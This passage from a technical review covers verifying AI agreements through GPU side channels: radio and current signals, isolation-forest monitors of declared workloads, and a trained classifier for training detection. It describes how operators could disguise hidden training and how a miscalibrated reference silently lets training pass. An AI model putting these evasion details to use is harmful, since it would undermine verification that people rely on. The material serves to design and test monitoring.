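The attacker's list of layer labels also has to account for software. A GPU can compute the same convolution by several algorithms, and Xiao and colleagues found that these produce different radio signals. Some frameworks also merge neighbouring operations, such as a convolution and the activation after it, so Xiao and colleagues add labels for the combinations. Maia and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by running the network on unusual software for which the attacker has no training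 data.

Even a complete and correct list of layers does not determine the architecture, because layers can connect in different ways. Kurian and colleagues varied which earlier layer fed into an addition and got the same trace each time. Maia and colleagues inserted operations whose results the network never used. Their classifier identified these operations correctly, but the reconstructed architecture was wrong.

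### What a verifier would still not know

A verifier can't determine from a recovered architecture whether a GPU is training a model, because a network has the same layers during training and inference. All of these studies recorded only inference. Maia and colleagues suggest that their method might extend to training if the attacker could isolate the forward passes. A verifier would instead want to isolate the backward pass and the optimizer update. Adding these to the list of steps seems worth trying, but none of these studies tested it.

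They also did not test large language models running across many GPUs. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed variants of BERT but not Llama, though they showed that Llama's radio signal has a visible structure. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) could see the number of generated tokens in the radio signal of a GPU running a small Llama model, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture.

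A large model's layers are usually spread over several GPUs, so a recording from one GPU may capture only part of the network. Xiao and colleagues propose using several antennas but leave this to future work. In a data centre, the antennas would also have to separate the target from many similar GPUs nearby. A verifier with physical access could instead put a magnetic sensor on each power cable. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a machine with several, as long as the cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

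## Can a verifier avoid unknown workloads by requiring every workload to be declared?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why so few computer networks used anomaly detection, despite years of research on it. Part of their answer was that the volume of normal traffic and its mix of applications can change greatly within hours, so a detector flags a lot of harmless activity that was missing from its training examples. The "closed world" in their title is the assumption that the examples of normal activity are complete.

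An agreement on AI could make the closed-world assumption true by requiring the operator to declare every workload. As Kimpson points out, anything else would then be an anomaly by rule, however harmless it is. The verifier would check whether a workload was declared instead of whether it is training. Any unknown workload would have a correct label, "undeclared", and the verifier would need no examples of it.

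*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the measurements could work. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code and watch the chips run approved work, such as inference with a particular language model, while recording power draw, network traffic or similar signals. After their access ends, the signals must stay close to one of the recordings. If they don't, the inspectors can ask to see the code again.

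Scher and Thiergart expect this method to be harder to fool than an ordinary training detector. If training keeps a chip's arithmetic units 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could disguise training from an ordinary detector by running it at half speed, which a government might well accept. To pass as declared work, the training would have to look like inference with one particular model on one particular cluster. The inspectors also record on the operator's own chips, so the method avoids the loss of accuracy that many classifiers suffer on unfamiliar hardware. The signals probably depend little on what the prompts are about, so the inspectors could record a model answering questions about sport without ever seeing its work on national security.

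*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes another way to check declarations. Chips would log short codes computed from a model's weights, and inspectors would compare these with the operator's training records. The inspectors would need to examine only enough chips to catch one from each large training run. However, an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can tamper with its logs, whereas a current sensor can stay under the verifier's control.

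### How an isolation forest scores a window

Kimpson, who found no earlier test of this approach with a sensor outside the chip, used an isolation forest fitted only to declared work. Each tree in the forest takes a random sample of the recorded windows. It picks a feature at random, cuts the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each part until the windows are separate or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A new window follows the same cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts along its path, h(x), over all the trees and converts it to a score, which Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, write as

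s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(ψ − 1)) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ, and ψ is the number of windows in each tree's sample. Kimpson kept the default settings of a standard software library, and the documentation of scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* gives the default as 256 windows per tree. That makes c about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer cuts scores higher. (The trees stop at a depth of eight, and the software adds an estimate of the cuts still needed.)

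The forest's score barely depends on how far outside the declared range a window lies. Suppose there is only one feature, and four declared windows have the values 10, 11, 12 and 13. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average number of cuts for this one-feature case. Their formula gives 2.5 for the two middle windows and 1.83 for the two at the edges. A new window with the value 30 also takes 1.83 cuts, because every cut falls between 10 and 13 and the new window always ends up with the one at 13. With 25 features, a window gets a high score mainly by being at or beyond the edge on many of them.

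This may explain why Kimpson's forest could not distinguish between kinds of undeclared work. Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score did not mean the work was more likely to be training.

### The test on one GPU

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 over 62 runs. All the AI work used the same small transformer with 168 million parameters. The declared work was text generation, prompt reading (prefill) and idle time. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways, such as by alternating it with inference.

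Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 five-second windows of declared work. Another 340 windows from a different day, half of text generation and half of idle time, were used to set the threshold. Kimpson chose 0.629, the score that only 5% of these windows exceeded. At this threshold, the forest flags a window if isolating it takes fewer than about 6.9 cuts on average.

It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, whichever disguise the training used, excluding windows that contain only part of a training step. On new recordings of declared work, it flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle ones. These false-alarm rates come from a separate test day. The detection rates are less independent than the false-alarm rates because Kimpson had measured detection on development recordings before scoring the test day.

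A verifier would watch continuously, so Kimpson also ran the forest as a monitor on the test day's recordings. It scored a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three of the last five. The recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. The monitor caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, about the minimum for a rule that needs three flags. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so those detections are weaker evidence, though this would matter little to a verifier who was already investigating.

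The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour. It raised no alarms during the 0.475 hours of text generation, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to six false alarms an hour. The GPU ran no prefill that day.

The margin between declared and hidden work was also small. In the hidden run that most resembled declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. The threshold is based on only 14 minutes each of text generation and idle time, and when Kimpson resampled these recordings, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641. The gap between 0.641 and 0.658 is less than half a cut. None of the disguises tested had been adapted to the monitor, and the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had handled worst was not tested.

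Kimpson monitored one GPU with one probe, so it is unknown whether the method works on a large cluster. Simulations of a whole data centre are somewhat encouraging. In these, Kimpson and colleagues also used declared inference as the baseline, and their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

### What happens when the reference is incomplete

The reference consists of the windows used to fit the forest and the separate windows used to set the threshold. Even an honest operator and careful inspectors could forget to record a workload, so Kimpson tested what happens when one is missing from the reference.

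| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prefill, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

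In the middle row, idle time is missing from both parts of the reference, so the monitor treats it as an anomaly. This makes the monitor useless, but the problem is obvious. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the forest likewise flagged every prefill window.

The last row is more dangerous. When text generation alone set the threshold, it was 0.569, or about 8.3 cuts. Idle windows look very different from text generation, so a forest trained only on text generation gives them much higher scores. When they make up half of the threshold recordings, they account for all of the highest scores. The rule still sets the threshold so that 5% of all the windows exceed it, and those are now the top tenth of the idle windows. This raised the threshold to 0.786, or about 3.6 cuts. Hidden training also differs from text generation, but less than idle time does, and none of its windows scored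 above the new threshold.

The verifier would see no sign of this, because the monitor raised as few alarms on declared work as a functioning one would. Prefill was also missing from the fit, but the higher threshold hid that mistake by flagging no prefill windows, whereas the lower one had flagged all of them.

The simplest precaution is to include in the fit every workload used to set the threshold. Plotting the threshold recordings by workload would also help, since a group that scores far above the rest is easy to spot. Neither precaution shows that the monitor detects training, so Kimpson recommends running some known training as a check. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows and the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%, so a single run would have exposed the failure.

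Ordinary training is a fairly easy test for the monitor, so the verifier should also test it on known training that closely resembles the declared work. The verifier therefore still needs examples of training, but for testing the monitor rather than fitting it. Inspectors must also make sure that the reference is a genuine recording of the declared work, because the monitor will accept any workload the reference contains.

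### Change, new work and a growing reference

A reference is useful only while the same work keeps producing the same signal. Text generation did so over five days. The complete reference flagged only five of 850 windows from five runs, each the first window of its run, but three of the five runs had also been used to build the reference. Idle time varied more. The forest flagged 9% of the idle windows used to set the threshold, but only 0.1% of those recorded a day earlier.

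A reference from a single session did much worse. Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows spread over about four minutes of one text-generation run, and did this for three runs on different days. On average, these references flagged 29% of the same work on other days. They also flagged 11% of the rest of their own run, so part of the problem was having too few windows. The remaining difference suggests that the signal changes from day to day. Recording the work in several sessions is a sensible fix, but five days of data cannot show how long a reference would last. A new version of the serving software or a change in how many users share a GPU could suddenly make it out of date.

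New legitimate work always raises an alarm, because the rule treats an unfamiliar language model the same as a secret training run. An operator can avoid the alarm by declaring the new workload in advance, but the inspectors then have to return, see the code and add the workload to the reference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this access is burdensome. They suggest the inspectors might have to live on site, with limited communication with their own country, until what they have learned is no longer sensitive. If a company changes its models every few weeks, inspection could become permanent.

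They are fairly optimistic about the number of recordings, because they expect a large share of AI chips to run inference with a few popular models. But it is unclear how finely the operator would have to divide its work. Inference with the same model on 16 GPUs and on 128 GPUs might need one recording or two. Suppose an operator serves 20 models on three types of cluster, and inspectors record each combination for 15 minutes on four different days. That comes to 60 hours of recording, which seems manageable.

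A more serious concern is that hidden work is more likely to resemble something in a larger reference. Kimpson's single forest could accept text generation, prefill and idle time and still catch training, but Kimpson did not test whether this holds as the declared work becomes more varied. Zheng and colleagues found that isolation forests are less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the normal data than a method based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. If the declared work covers both ends of a feature's range, an undeclared workload between them might escape notice. Fitting a separate forest to each declared workload could reduce this risk, since a workload in the gap would lie outside each forest's normal data, but each extra forest would add its own errors.

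The verifier may not have to explain every alarm. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the operator shows that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. If 3% of the time on 1,000 GPUs matches no recording, that equals 30 GPUs running continuously, or about 65,000 GPU-hours in 90 days. Whether the verifier can ignore that much time depends on the size of the training run the agreement prohibits. It also depends on how often the monitor misclassifies hidden training as declared work, because that training would not appear in the 3%.

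### What a trained classifier does better

An alarm from Kimpson's one-class monitor indicates only that a workload is undeclared, whereas an alarm from a trained classifier indicates training. The difference was clearest on undeclared non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication, where the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and a random forest built to recognise training raised no alarms. If an agreement restricts only training and a data centre runs many kinds of scientific work, the classifier is likely to raise far fewer false alarms.

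Kimpson trained this random forest on the same GPU, using the declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work and every disguise except the one under test. The forest nearly matched the one-class model. It caught all 188 episodes and every window of hidden training, except for some windows in runs where the operator had varied the timing of the training steps. In the worst of those runs, it caught 76% of the windows. On text generation, it raised three alarms in 0.475 hours and the one-class model raised none, but that is too little time to establish a real difference.

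The classifier's threshold was fragile, however. Kimpson set it by the same 5% rule, and because almost 99% of the declared windows scored exactly zero, the threshold was also zero. If the first stage labelled a window as AI work, a single vote for "training" among the second stage's 500 trees was enough to flag it. A slight change in the declared work could therefore cause many false alarms. A verifier could choose a higher threshold, but it might then miss more hidden training.

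A version of the classifier trained without disguised examples also caught every window of the hardest hidden run, although it flagged 5.3% of text generation. The published forests, which had no recordings of Kimpson's declared work, either missed that run or labelled all prefill as training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recording the operator's own work on the operator's own GPU, and a trained classifier can use those recordings too. Unlike the classifier, the one-class model can flag a workload that resembles none of the verifier's examples without having to label it as training, inference or non-AI work.

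A verifier could use the one-class monitor to decide whether something needs explaining, and the classifier to help decide which alarms to investigate first. The verifier should not dismiss an alarm just because the classifier labels the work "inference", since an undeclared workload may be of a kind the classifier was not trained on.
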